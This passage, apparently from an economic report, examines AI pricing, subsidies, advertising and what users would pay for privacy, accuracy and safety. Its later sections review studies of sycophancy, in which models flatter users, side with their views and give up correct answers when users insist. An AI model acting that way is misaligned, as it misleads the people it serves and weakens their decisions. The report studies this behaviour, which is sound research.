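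Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing in the third quarter. Even if all of that computing had served customers, Anthropic would have had 42 cents of each dollar of revenue left after paying for it. Some of the computing went to training, so the margin on serving alone must be higher, at least before other direct costs. The share of sales that cloud partners keep could be a large one, since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* criticizes Anthropic for counting sales before deducting partners' shares. An anonymous investment memo by Galileo Research (2026) cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that the margin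 on running Claude rose from 38% to over 70%.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both appear to sell the average paid token for more than it costs to serve, as Epoch AI also concluded for OpenAI. OpenAI depends far more on outside money, so Anthropic, the safety-focused company in this comparison, is competing against a larger subsidy than its own.

### Who covers the difference

An average can hide many customers who pay less than they cost to serve. Most of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users pay nothing, and OpenAI covers the cost of answering them with money from paying customers and investors.

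Some free use goes to businesses. Marty Kausas, who runs the customer-support company Pylon, estimates that Pylon received $1.6 million in free tokens from one AI vendor in the first seven months of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Two other vendors gave it $65,000 and $10,000.

Companies also give away subscriptions to people who might pay later. In 2025, Google offered students in several countries a free year of its paid Gemini plan, and OpenAI gave users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan. The same year, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to US federal agencies for $1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft give startups cloud credits that can also be spent on AI models, so a young company may not have to pay for a model until its credits run out.

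Google can fund Gemini from search advertising, but it also designs its own chips, which can make a model cheaper to run. A low Gemini price may therefore reflect a subsidy, a cost advantage or both. The same is true of low prices for Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com reports that electricity costs less in China and that developers there accept thin margins to win customers. Some Chinese local governments have also subsidized power for data centers that use domestic chips.

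### A $200 plan at API prices

Flat monthly plans can also fall below cost when customers use them heavily. Suppose a programmer on Anthropic's $200 plan runs coding agents on Claude Opus 5.5 for much of the day. Agents reread their files and earlier work at every step, so in a month they might take in a billion tokens, 90% of them stored from earlier steps, and write 12 million. At API prices, the bill would be:

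- $400 for 100 million new input tokens at $4 per million
- $360 for 900 million stored tokens at 40 cents per million
- $240 for 12 million output tokens at $20 per million

The total is $1,000, not counting the small charge for storing text. If the plan's limits allow this much use, the programmer gets an 80% discount.

Anthropic's loss is smaller than $800, because API prices include a profit. With a 50% margin, the work costs Anthropic $500 and it loses $300 on this subscriber. With a 70% margin, it loses $100. If another subscriber on the same plan uses only $40 worth of tokens, Anthropic earns $180 from that person at a 50% margin, so two such light users more than pay for one heavy user. A flat plan can be profitable, but only while heavy users are rare, and software that runs agents all day makes them more common.

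### When flat rates ended

Providers responded by limiting heavy use. In June 2025, GitHub, Microsoft's software platform, began charging for requests to the better models beyond a monthly allowance. In August 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits to its subscriptions after some customers ran its coding agent around the clock.

Anthropic later stopped customers from running outside agent software on its subscriptions. Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, had been running 1,000 agents on a top Claude model under plans that cost $200 a month per employee. Its chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that paying by use would have cost about $100,000 a day, or $3 million a month. Even with a separate subscription for each agent, Telnyx would have paid only $200,000 a month. The price it faced therefore rose at least 15-fold, although list prices did not change.

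Telnyx moved most of the work to Z.ai's models, which now run its 1,400 agents. But it kept Claude Fable to plan the work and OpenAI's Sol to review it.

Other firms now pay by use from the start. Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan costs $20 per seat each month, plus all model use at API rates. Usage charges brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many employers capped what their staff could spend on AI and then looked for cheaper models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending by steering staff toward Kimi and Z.ai's models.

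These reactions are partly to the price itself and partly to seeing a price at all. Cursor, a maker of coding software, priced the job of building a web browser at a little over $10,000 using GPT-5.5 throughout, and at $1,339 splitting the work between its own model and Claude Opus 4.8. A customer on a flat plan would have had little reason to compare the two. Some of the business that closed providers lost in 2026 was therefore work that customers would never have given them at full price.

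### OpenAI's price cuts

In March 2026, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* predicted that AI subsidies would end, because OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to go public and shareholders would demand wider margins. Four months later, OpenAI cut its prices for GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and for Terra by 20%.

OpenAI credited the price cuts to cheaper serving. It said rewritten software had helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%, and experiments had raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. If the two gains are separate, together they lower the cost by about 30%, which more than covers Terra's price cut. But Luna's serving cost would have had to fall by 80% to keep the same percentage margin.

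OpenAI may still have made money on Luna after its input price fell from $1 per million tokens to 20 cents. If those tokens cost 20 cents to serve at launch, a 30% saving would lower the cost to 14 cents, and OpenAI would still earn 6 cents. If they cost 50 cents at launch, they would now cost 35 cents, and OpenAI would lose 15. A price cut reduces gross margin unless better hardware or fuller use of it makes up the difference (PitchBook, 2026). The investor Tunguz left open whether Luna's new price reflected a cost breakthrough or an attempt to capture the market.

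The timing suggests that competition played a large part. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* notes that the cuts came three weeks after launch, though companies often wait months, and that cheap Chinese models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. Caixin's *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering large cuts in mid-June, before it released GPT-5.6, because it thought Anthropic might make them too.

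OpenAI's half-price sale of both models on OpenRouter was a marketing expense, even if the discounted price still covered the cost of serving them, because that cost presumably didn't double when the sale ended. The permanent cuts look more like the result of efficiency. OpenAI later priced GPT-6 Luna at half of its predecessor's reduced price, which would be an odd choice if the company were losing heavily on every token. But OpenAI's investors have tolerated losses of over $10 billion a quarter, so a subsidy is still possible.

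### The pressure on a safety-focused provider

Customers judge a price partly by what they are used to paying. A programmer who has had $1,000 worth of Claude for $200 will probably find $500 expensive, even if that only covers the provider's costs. A provider that wants to charge a few cents more for a safeguard then has to raise a price that customers already resent.

Anthropic has had to lower its prices too. Contractual discounts and price reductions on new models took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue, but nearly a quarter of its adjusted operating profit. The cuts also brought in customers, so their net cost was lower than that, and some of them may reflect lower serving costs.

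A provider that sells below its full cost also needs investors to keep funding it. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* calculates that OpenAI ended 2025 with about $25 billion in cash, roughly enough to cover one more year of operating losses. OpenAI then raised $122 billion in March 2026. According to Sacra, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it would take in from 2026 to 2030.

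Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, so it could pay its current bills without new investors. But it has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, including $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026. Customers had contracted to buy only $13.8 billion of its services. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) warns that Anthropic's margins would come under great pressure if demand slowed. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) finds that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of its largest computing deals by value, so safety research is easier to cut than a data center contract.

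New shareholders would find it hard to force such a cut. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors, and the company has a legal duty to balance profit against its public purpose. But Anthropic may still want to please potential investors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), argues that the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Lawyers' caution could explain some of that, but so could a belief within the company that investors don't want to pay for safety.

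### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising earns money from people who won't pay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called ads in a chatbot "unsettling" and a "last resort". OpenAI began showing them in ChatGPT in February 2026, as Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). The first tests covered the free tier and the $8-a-month Go plan. By August, the ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year.

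That is about $250 million a quarter, or 2.3% of OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter. Ad revenue would have to grow enormously to pay for free users, let alone research. The pressure to increase it is the main worry for honesty, because a company that depends on ads earns more when people chat longer and buy what advertisers sell. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but users can't easily check this because a slightly biased recommendation looks much like an honest one.

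Anthropic responded with Super Bowl commercials that mocked the idea of ads in a chatbot and promised to keep Claude free of them. The promise fits Anthropic's claim to put users' interests first, but it costs the company much less than it would cost OpenAI, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use. An analyst at the research firm Emarketer says in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* that Claude is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". The promise would be stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities if the company had hundreds of millions of free users to support. Anthropic also left open the possibility of changing the policy, saying that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider.

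There is little evidence that ads drove users away. Landymore reports that many were furious, but ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to more than a billion in August 2026. It might have grown faster without ads, and many people on paid plans never saw them. The $12 gap between the Go plan and the $20 plan doesn't show how much users would pay to avoid ads, because the more expensive plan also has better features.

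### Safety work that investors pay for

Subsidies can also help safety. Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021, almost two years before it released Claude, and used it for research into reliable and steerable AI. No customer would have paid for that work at the time. Investors can fund external safety in the same way, because they care about it or because they think a good safety record will make a company worth more in the long run.

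Large cash reserves also make it easier to turn customers away. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. A company with $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit can afford to close those accounts, while one that is struggling to pay its staff might ignore the violations.

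Without investors' money, providers would have much less to spend on research, including safety research. OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was about $5.6 billion, less than a third of its research budget, and safety teams would have had to compete for a share of that profit. But investors' money also pays for more powerful models and for discounts that take customers from more careful rivals. It helps safety most when it goes mainly to companies that would use it for safety, and in 2025 and 2026 investors put enormous sums into both OpenAI and Anthropic.

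## What users would pay for privacy, accuracy and safety

If enough customers were willing to pay for safety, they would be a steadier source of funding for it than investors. Researchers estimate what people would pay for each feature by asking them to choose between hypothetical plans, because list prices rarely isolate a single feature.

### How choices become dollar values

In a discrete-choice experiment, participants see two or more products at a time and pick one, or sometimes none. Researchers vary the price and the features independently, so over thousands of choices they can separate the effect of each.

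They assume that every product has a value V to the participant, plus a random part that they can't observe. For a product with one feature of interest,

V = β · feature − γ · price

where "feature" is 1 if the product has it and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β measures how much the feature attracts people, and γ how much each extra dollar puts them off. The logit formula then gives the probability that someone picks product 1 over product 2:

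P(1) = exp(V₁) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂))

If the two values are equal, a user has a 50% chance of choosing each product. When only product 1 has the feature, the values are equal if product 1 costs β/γ more than product 2, so β/γ is the willingness to pay for the feature.

*Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2025) used this method. The coefficient was 0.940 for a chatbot that is always right, compared with one that is right 60% of the time, and −0.095 for each yuan of the monthly price. Dividing 0.940 by 0.095 gives a willingness to pay of 9.9 yuan ($1.40) a month for the greater accuracy. The formula predicts that 61% of women will choose the accurate chatbot if it costs 5 yuan a month more than the other, and 38% if it costs 15 yuan more.

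*Efficient and Accessible Discrete Choice Experiments* (2025) explains that the result is an average and is always relative to a base level. It also depends as much on γ as on β. If participants give an imaginary price half the weight they would give a real one, every dollar value will be twice as high as it should be.

### Accuracy

More than half of the 9.9 yuan was for the first step in accuracy. The women would pay 5.9 yuan to go from 60% to 70%, only 0.8 yuan more to reach 90%, and another 3.2 yuan to reach 100%. The margins of error are wide, but a jump at the end would make sense because nobody has to check a chatbot that is always right, though no provider can offer one.

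These 957 women were patients at one hospital in Hebei Province, and most had a household income of less than 5,000 yuan ($705) a month per person. They answered between December 2022 and February 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, so few of them could have had much experience with a modern chatbot. The study is decent evidence that people value accuracy, but a weak guide to what an American subscriber would pay for it in 2026.

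Patients may also value a safeguard they can easily picture. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Medical Consultation in China*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,034 members of the public and 826 health professionals to choose between medical services. Both groups disliked chatbots working alone. The public preferred AI advice that a clinician had reviewed, though they liked seeing a doctor in person best.

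### Privacy and sponsored answers

Wang and colleagues found that whether the chatbot collected the women's questions and answers had no significant effect. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked American users about particular uses of their data and got a very different response. In June 2026, 1,999 users each made six choices, each time picking one of two monthly plans or neither. The plans differed in price, whether people reviewed conversations, whether the provider trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

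| Feature | Value per month | Value for non-sensitive and highly sensitive tasks | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 and $15.24 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | about the same | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 and $4.35 | 16% |
| Lower price | – | – | 38% |

Users who worried most about their data valued keeping it out of human review at more than $15 and out of training at almost $7. Providers that promise not to train on conversations may therefore be advertising the least valuable of the three guarantees.

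Users place a high value on avoiding human review, which is awkward for any provider whose staff read suspicious conversations to catch misuse. Zou didn't distinguish between reading a few flagged conversations and reading ordinary ones to improve the product, and users might object less to the first.

The dollar values look too high. In Zou's model the values are additive, so a plan with all three guarantees would be worth $20.63 a month more than the same plan without them, which is about the price of a standard subscription. Yet only 25% of the ChatGPT users in the survey paid for a personal plan at all. Zou also left "neither" choices out of the estimates, so the estimates describe people who had already accepted one of the plans.

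Participants responded weakly to price, too. An extra dollar changed only about one choice in 100. At that rate, a plan that costs $10 more than an otherwise identical one would still be chosen about 40% of the time, which is hard to imagine with real purchases. Careless answers could explain this without distorting the dollar values, because they weaken the response to price and privacy alike. But people who aren't spending their own money have a particular reason to neglect price, and neglecting it would inflate all three values.

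### Concern without payment

Over 80% of Zou's participants said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant was trained on what they wrote.

Zou argues that ignorance explains the gap better than indifference. Users who knew their assistant's training policy had adopted 0.34 more protective tools, out of five, than similar users who didn't. The five tools include temporary chats, deleting history and paying for privacy. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools.

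This comparison understates the importance of concern, because a two-point difference in concern predicts as much protection as knowing the policy does. People may also learn the policy as a result of protecting themselves, since they are likely to come across it in the settings. Better information might still increase demand for privacy, but Zou's survey can't show by how much.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tension among 300 American ChatGPT users. About 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive, and on average, participants said they wouldn't give a chatbot access to their email, search history or device even for a subscription worth $200 a month. But 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and 35% their finances. They may still have been consistent, because someone with a worrying symptom benefits immediately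 from describing it, and a premium subscription may be worth far less than $200 to someone who would never buy one.

When people consider handing whole tasks to an AI agent, saving money seems to matter more than privacy. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about tasks such as booking travel and managing their finances. People who expected to save money were more willing to automate a task. Privacy concern made no difference once the researchers adjusted for other factors, including trust in the agent, but privacy worries may make people less willing to automate partly by reducing that trust.

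### What trust in Claude is worth

In Zou's survey on trust, 59% of users who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT placed Claude higher, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, but for only 41% of people who had heard of it and didn't use it. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it, but acknowledges that people who already trust an assistant may be more likely to adopt it.

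Trust has not made Claude popular with consumers. It was the main assistant for 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini. But 34% of Claude users had a paid plan, slightly more than ChatGPT's 32% and far more than Gemini's 18%.

That 34% is not good evidence that users pay for safety, because Claude's lead over ChatGPT is small enough to be chance and comes entirely from plans that employers and schools pay for. Among ChatGPT's users, 25% paid for a plan themselves, compared with 23% of Claude's. Claude was also the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, and programmers have good reasons to buy a subscription whatever they think of the company. The choice experiment didn't name the plans' providers, so the survey didn't measure the dollar value of Anthropic's reputation.

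Zou works for Profound, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers. Profound therefore has a commercial interest in attitudes to sponsored content, although human review coming first doesn't obviously help its business.

### Bidding real money for a guarantee

People take prices more seriously when they have to pay them. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people played a shopping game for coins worth 2 cents each. A standard basket of products earned them 20 coins. A basket personalized by an AI earned them 35, but to get it they had to share data that might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would raise a later price by 30 coins.

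The researchers told some participants that the chance of a leak was 30%, and others only that it was between 10% and 50%. A comparison group faced the same possible loss from a lottery instead of a leak. About half of the participants who knew the exact odds chose the AI, whether they risked a leak or a lottery loss. Among those given only the range, 56% chose it in the lottery version, but only 42% did when preference data might leak and 34% when their age, gender and income might. Vague privacy risks evidently deter people more than precise ones, so a provider that can prove how well it protects data might gain customers even without charging extra.

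Participants could then bid up to 30 coins for a label that removed the risk of a leak in a second round. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Because a bid decided whether people bought the label but not the price, their best strategy was to bid what the label was worth to them.

Participants who had used the AI bid an average of 17.7 coins (35 cents), compared with 13.6 (27 cents) for those who had not. The personalized basket's whole advantage was 15 coins, so nobody had a financial reason to bid more than that. When the risk of a leak was known to be 30%, AI users could expect to lose only 9 coins to leaks, yet they bid 17.3. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people will overpay for certainty about privacy.

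But the bids were about as high in the lottery version, where participants were buying protection from a random charge, so most of the overpayment can't have been for privacy. The middle of the permitted range was also 15 coins, and people who aren't sure what to bid often choose a number near the middle.

Participants raised their bids by about 3 to 4 coins (6 to 7 cents) after learning that their data had leaked, while people who had lost the lottery left theirs nearly unchanged. This is a better sign of a privacy motive. The experiment shows that people will spend small sums on a guarantee. But they could trust this one completely, and its benefit was immediate and easy to calculate, which is rarely true of a provider's promises about data.

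### How much value users keep

Providers collect only a small part of what AI is worth to the public. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a random sum from $1 to $500. In March 2026, the average user would have required $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year.

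OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft together earned an estimated $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025. The researchers therefore conclude that users keep most of the benefit as consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Even a few percent of $172 billion would pay for a lot of safety work.

Providers can't capture most of this surplus, though. Half of users would have given up AI for about $11, less than a $20 subscription. If everyone valued it at that median, the total would be only $16 billion a year. The average is much higher because some people value AI far more, including the 12% who turned down $500. With flat monthly plans, providers can't charge these people much more than everyone else.

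People also usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. The question was about losing every chatbot at once. A Claude user who lost only Claude could switch to ChatGPT or Gemini, so Anthropic can charge that person only for Claude's advantage over those alternatives. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuations between users of different tools.

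### Why stated premiums run high

In *Over half of consumers will pay more for brands that are transparent* (2026) by Usercentrics, which sells software for managing consent to data collection, 52% of consumers say they would pay more, by an average of 7%, for brands that are open about how they use AI with customers' data. The survey covered 11,000 people, according to Spielwarenmesse's *Usercentrics report highlights growing importance of AI transparency*, but a large sample doesn't make hypothetical answers more truthful.

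Pearl, which sells AI answers backed by human experts, found that 42% of Gen Z and 61% of millennials would pay for AI if its answers were more accurate (EMARKETER, *Consumers will pay up for more accurate AI responses*). The finding doesn't include how much they would pay, and "more accurate" is vague.

Respondents in such surveys can say yes without spending anything, and yes sounds like the responsible answer. The question also draws attention to a feature that a shopper might never notice, and assumes that the company will deliver it. These problems affect independent research too, but a sponsor with something to sell has less reason to correct them. The amounts also depend heavily on the method. A 7% premium on a $20 plan is $1.40, while Zou's value for avoiding human review would be a 56% premium.

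Spending data can also mislead. In Deloitte's 2025 *Connected Consumer* survey of about 3,500 Americans, Fineberg, Hupfer and colleagues found that people who considered their technology providers both innovative and responsible with data spent 62% more on devices than people who considered them neither. Deloitte takes this as a sign that responsible innovation pays. But innovation alone could explain the difference, and people who love gadgets may both buy more and think better of the companies that make them. In the same survey, half of the AI users who didn't pay said the main reason was that free tools were good enough.

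A few people pay to avoid practices they distrust. New England Public Media (2026) interviewed a ChatGPT user who feared that advertisers would influence its answers. She still used ChatGPT to book vacations, but researched products with a subscription to Kagi, a smaller search and AI service that promotes its privacy. Her choice suggests there is a market for ad-free answers, but we can't estimate its size from one customer.

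### The missing price of external safety

No published experiment appears to have measured what customers would pay for misuse prevention or tests for catastrophic risk, as opposed to private benefits such as accuracy, privacy and freedom from ads. Two larger choice experiments, listed on a public registry without results so far, won't measure this either. Benedetti and Blasco (2026), in *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, planned to ask 2,310 students in six European countries about price, accuracy, privacy and usage limits. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, planned to have about 5,000 Americans choose between private assistants, and to offer half of them a government one as well.

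In polls that don't mention cost, people say they want external safety. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely American voters, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation.

In principle, people should be willing to pay a lot for AI safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That figure is a calculation of what safety should be worth, and no one has observed people paying it.

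A customer also can't buy this kind of safety alone. Suppose a $1 billion program lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which is worth $1,000 to each person at Jones's rate. If the benefit is proportional to spending, a $10 contribution is worth a thousandth of a cent to the customer who makes it, but about $3,000 to 300 million Americans together. An altruistic customer therefore has a strong reason to pay, and even a selfish one could sensibly vote for a law that makes everyone contribute.

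Research on energy use suggests how customers might behave, because the benefits of using less energy, like those of safety, go mostly to other people. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), an experiment with 365 participants, found that telling people how much energy models use raised the odds of their choosing a small, efficient one more than 12-fold. If 20% would have chosen it without that information, the increase would bring the share to about 75%. Participants gave up some expected performance but no money.

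People are less generous when the sacrifice is more noticeable. Students in *When LLMs Slow Down* (2026) were more willing to use a chatbot's low-carbon modes if they recognized the carbon savings, but the odds of choosing the two slowest modes were still about 87% lower than for a quicker one. In *From Perception to Action* (2026), a survey of 77 people, 31% of chatbot users supported payments to offset carbon emissions and 44% opposed them. Similarly, many customers may well choose external safety when it requires no sacrifice, but few when it does. But a catastrophe caused by AI might frighten people more than emissions do, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

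### An experiment that would measure it

A researcher could add external safety to a choice experiment like Zou's. Participants would choose between plans that answer their questions identically but differ in price and in how well they resist misuse. Each description could state how long experts needed to get help with a biological weapon, such as the ten minutes and seven hours that the UK AI Security Institute recorded for two models. Some plans should also refuse a few harmless requests, because real safeguards do.

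Half of the participants would decide only for themselves whether to pay more for a safeguard, while the other half would vote on a rule that gives every provider the same safeguard and raises everyone's price by the same amount. *The value of safety or the value of the good?* (Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison for traffic safety in Sweden, presenting measures as either private or public goods. If people would vote for a $5 increase but pay only 50 cents on their own, regulation could raise money for AI safety that a safety-focused provider can't get from its customers.

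The experiment would also need real money, as in *PRISM-X* (2026), where participants talk to four AI assistants and bid for a weekly subscription to each, knowing that they may have to buy one. For external safety, the researcher could sell the same assistant in two versions and give part of the price of one to independent safety testing. Both versions would be of the same quality, so any extra that people bid would be for the benefit to others.

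The experiment would need a large sample because users might pay only a small premium. At the price sensitivity Zou measured, a feature worth $1 a month would shift about one choice in 100. Detecting this reliably takes roughly 20,000 choices between plans that differ in the feature. If half of the pairs differ in it, the experiment needs about 6,500 people making six choices each, more than three times Zou's sample. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, so the managers who sign its contracts would need a separate experiment. It would use their companies' legal risks and budgets in place of a monthly fee.

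## Whether users choose honest or flattering models

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they expected from AI. But an honest assistant sometimes has to tell a user that her business plan is weak or that she started an argument, and she may enjoy that less than she expected.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of telling the truth or giving good advice. If marginal customers like it, honesty has a negative value in Spence's condition, and a candid provider has to lower its price to keep them. People's willingness to pay for accuracy doesn't show that they prefer honest models, because someone who wants accurate answers in general may still dislike an answer that corrects her.

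### Comparing candid and flattering assistants

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with conflicts between people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict in which members of an online forum had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then saw an AI response that sided with either the narrator or the forum. In another, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or didn't.

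In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. After the live chats, people who had talked to it rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other participants did, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. An honest answer would have partly benefited the other person in the conflict, who wasn't a customer.

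In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans described a personal problem and had a short conversation about it with each of three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version affirmed their views, another stayed neutral and the third challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They typically said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

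The remaining 45.4% picked a less flattering assistant without any discount. A company can do well with a minority that size, and Claude's share of consumers is far smaller.

Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini four personalities. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, two others were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and an ordinary version had no such instructions. The researchers first tested all four on benchmarks. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version gave the right answer in the end 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. Without this pressure, all four scored about the same.

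Two hundred people then each discussed three policy issues, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. But the two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one.

In an even larger experiment, participants slightly disliked extra flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave each of 1,510 Americans ten of 30 tasks, which ranged from estimating a tax bill to dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then in most tasks chatted with an AI for up to four minutes before deciding. In the ordinary version, 62% of the AI's arguments supported the participant's leaning. Adding an instruction to make participants feel confident in their leaning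 raised this to 77%.

Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. About 65% wanted the same chatbot again. That share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic one, but the difference could be due to chance. These effects are tiny, but with about 10,000 conversations, a strong preference for more flattery would have been hard to miss.

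### How much flattery, and about what

These results are compatible if users like some agreement and today's models already provide it. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot affirmed people about as often as commercial models do, so the other chatbot was less agreeable than the products people are used to. Conlon and Schwardmann tested only the opposite change, from ordinary to more sycophantic, while Naveed and Fain tested changes in both directions.

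| Experiment | Less flattery than usual | More flattery than usual |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Lower quality ratings (the usual level scored about 9% higher) | Not tested |
| Naveed and Fain | 0.5 to 0.8 points lower on five-point scales | No significant change |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Not tested | 0.03 to 0.07 points lower on five-point scales |

The choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues doesn't fit in this table because it didn't include an ordinary version of the assistant. The researchers used a second model to strip praise and agreement from the neutral assistant's answers, which probably made it more reserved than any popular product.

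Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1, gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Average sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. Companies may already have found the level that users like. If so, they have little to gain from more flattery, but a company that cuts it sharply risks lower ratings. The most popular level could also be somewhat below that of the experiment's ordinary chatbot, since about three quarters of the 102 models were less sycophantic than it was.

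What users want probably also depends on the task. Someone working out her taxes wants the correct figure, while someone describing a fight with her sister may want comfort. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more eager to consult the AI about tasks with a correct answer than about moral ones. Using its own automatic classifier, Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage Willison quotes in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*. The work that Anthropic's business customers pay for, such as writing software, usually leaves less room for flattery.

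Users can reward honesty only if they notice its benefits. People who discussed the four-day workweek had no answer key, so they couldn't see that the strongly sycophantic model would abandon a correct answer under pressure. Naveed and Fain also had 198 people revise emails with one of the four versions. Feedback from the objective version led people to add about 15 words, compared with 9 for the ordinary one, but scores from an automated grader showed no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. A user who was fined because a model agreed with her bad tax advice might rate the model very differently, but these experiments didn't test that.

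Tone is another possible explanation. The objective version disagreed more, but it may also have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain can't separate the two effects. The difference matters to a safety-focused provider because it can train a model to be both warm and candid if users dislike only the tone, but a warmer tone will have a limited effect if they dislike being told they're wrong.

Users didn't tire of flattery in a three-week study, though they might over a longer period. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people discuss personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI in 12 sessions, or use no AI. Users of the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful than the others did. They also felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew over the three weeks, even though the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions. By the end, they were nearly as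 inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). Dropout rates didn't differ significantly between the three versions, but the researchers paid participants to finish, so this is weak evidence about whether flattery keeps customers.

Longer experience with AI may teach people to discount flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together even though it tended to agree with users, and the effect was larger among those who used AI at least weekly. These regular users may enjoy the agreement without taking it too seriously.

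### What people bid for the models they preferred

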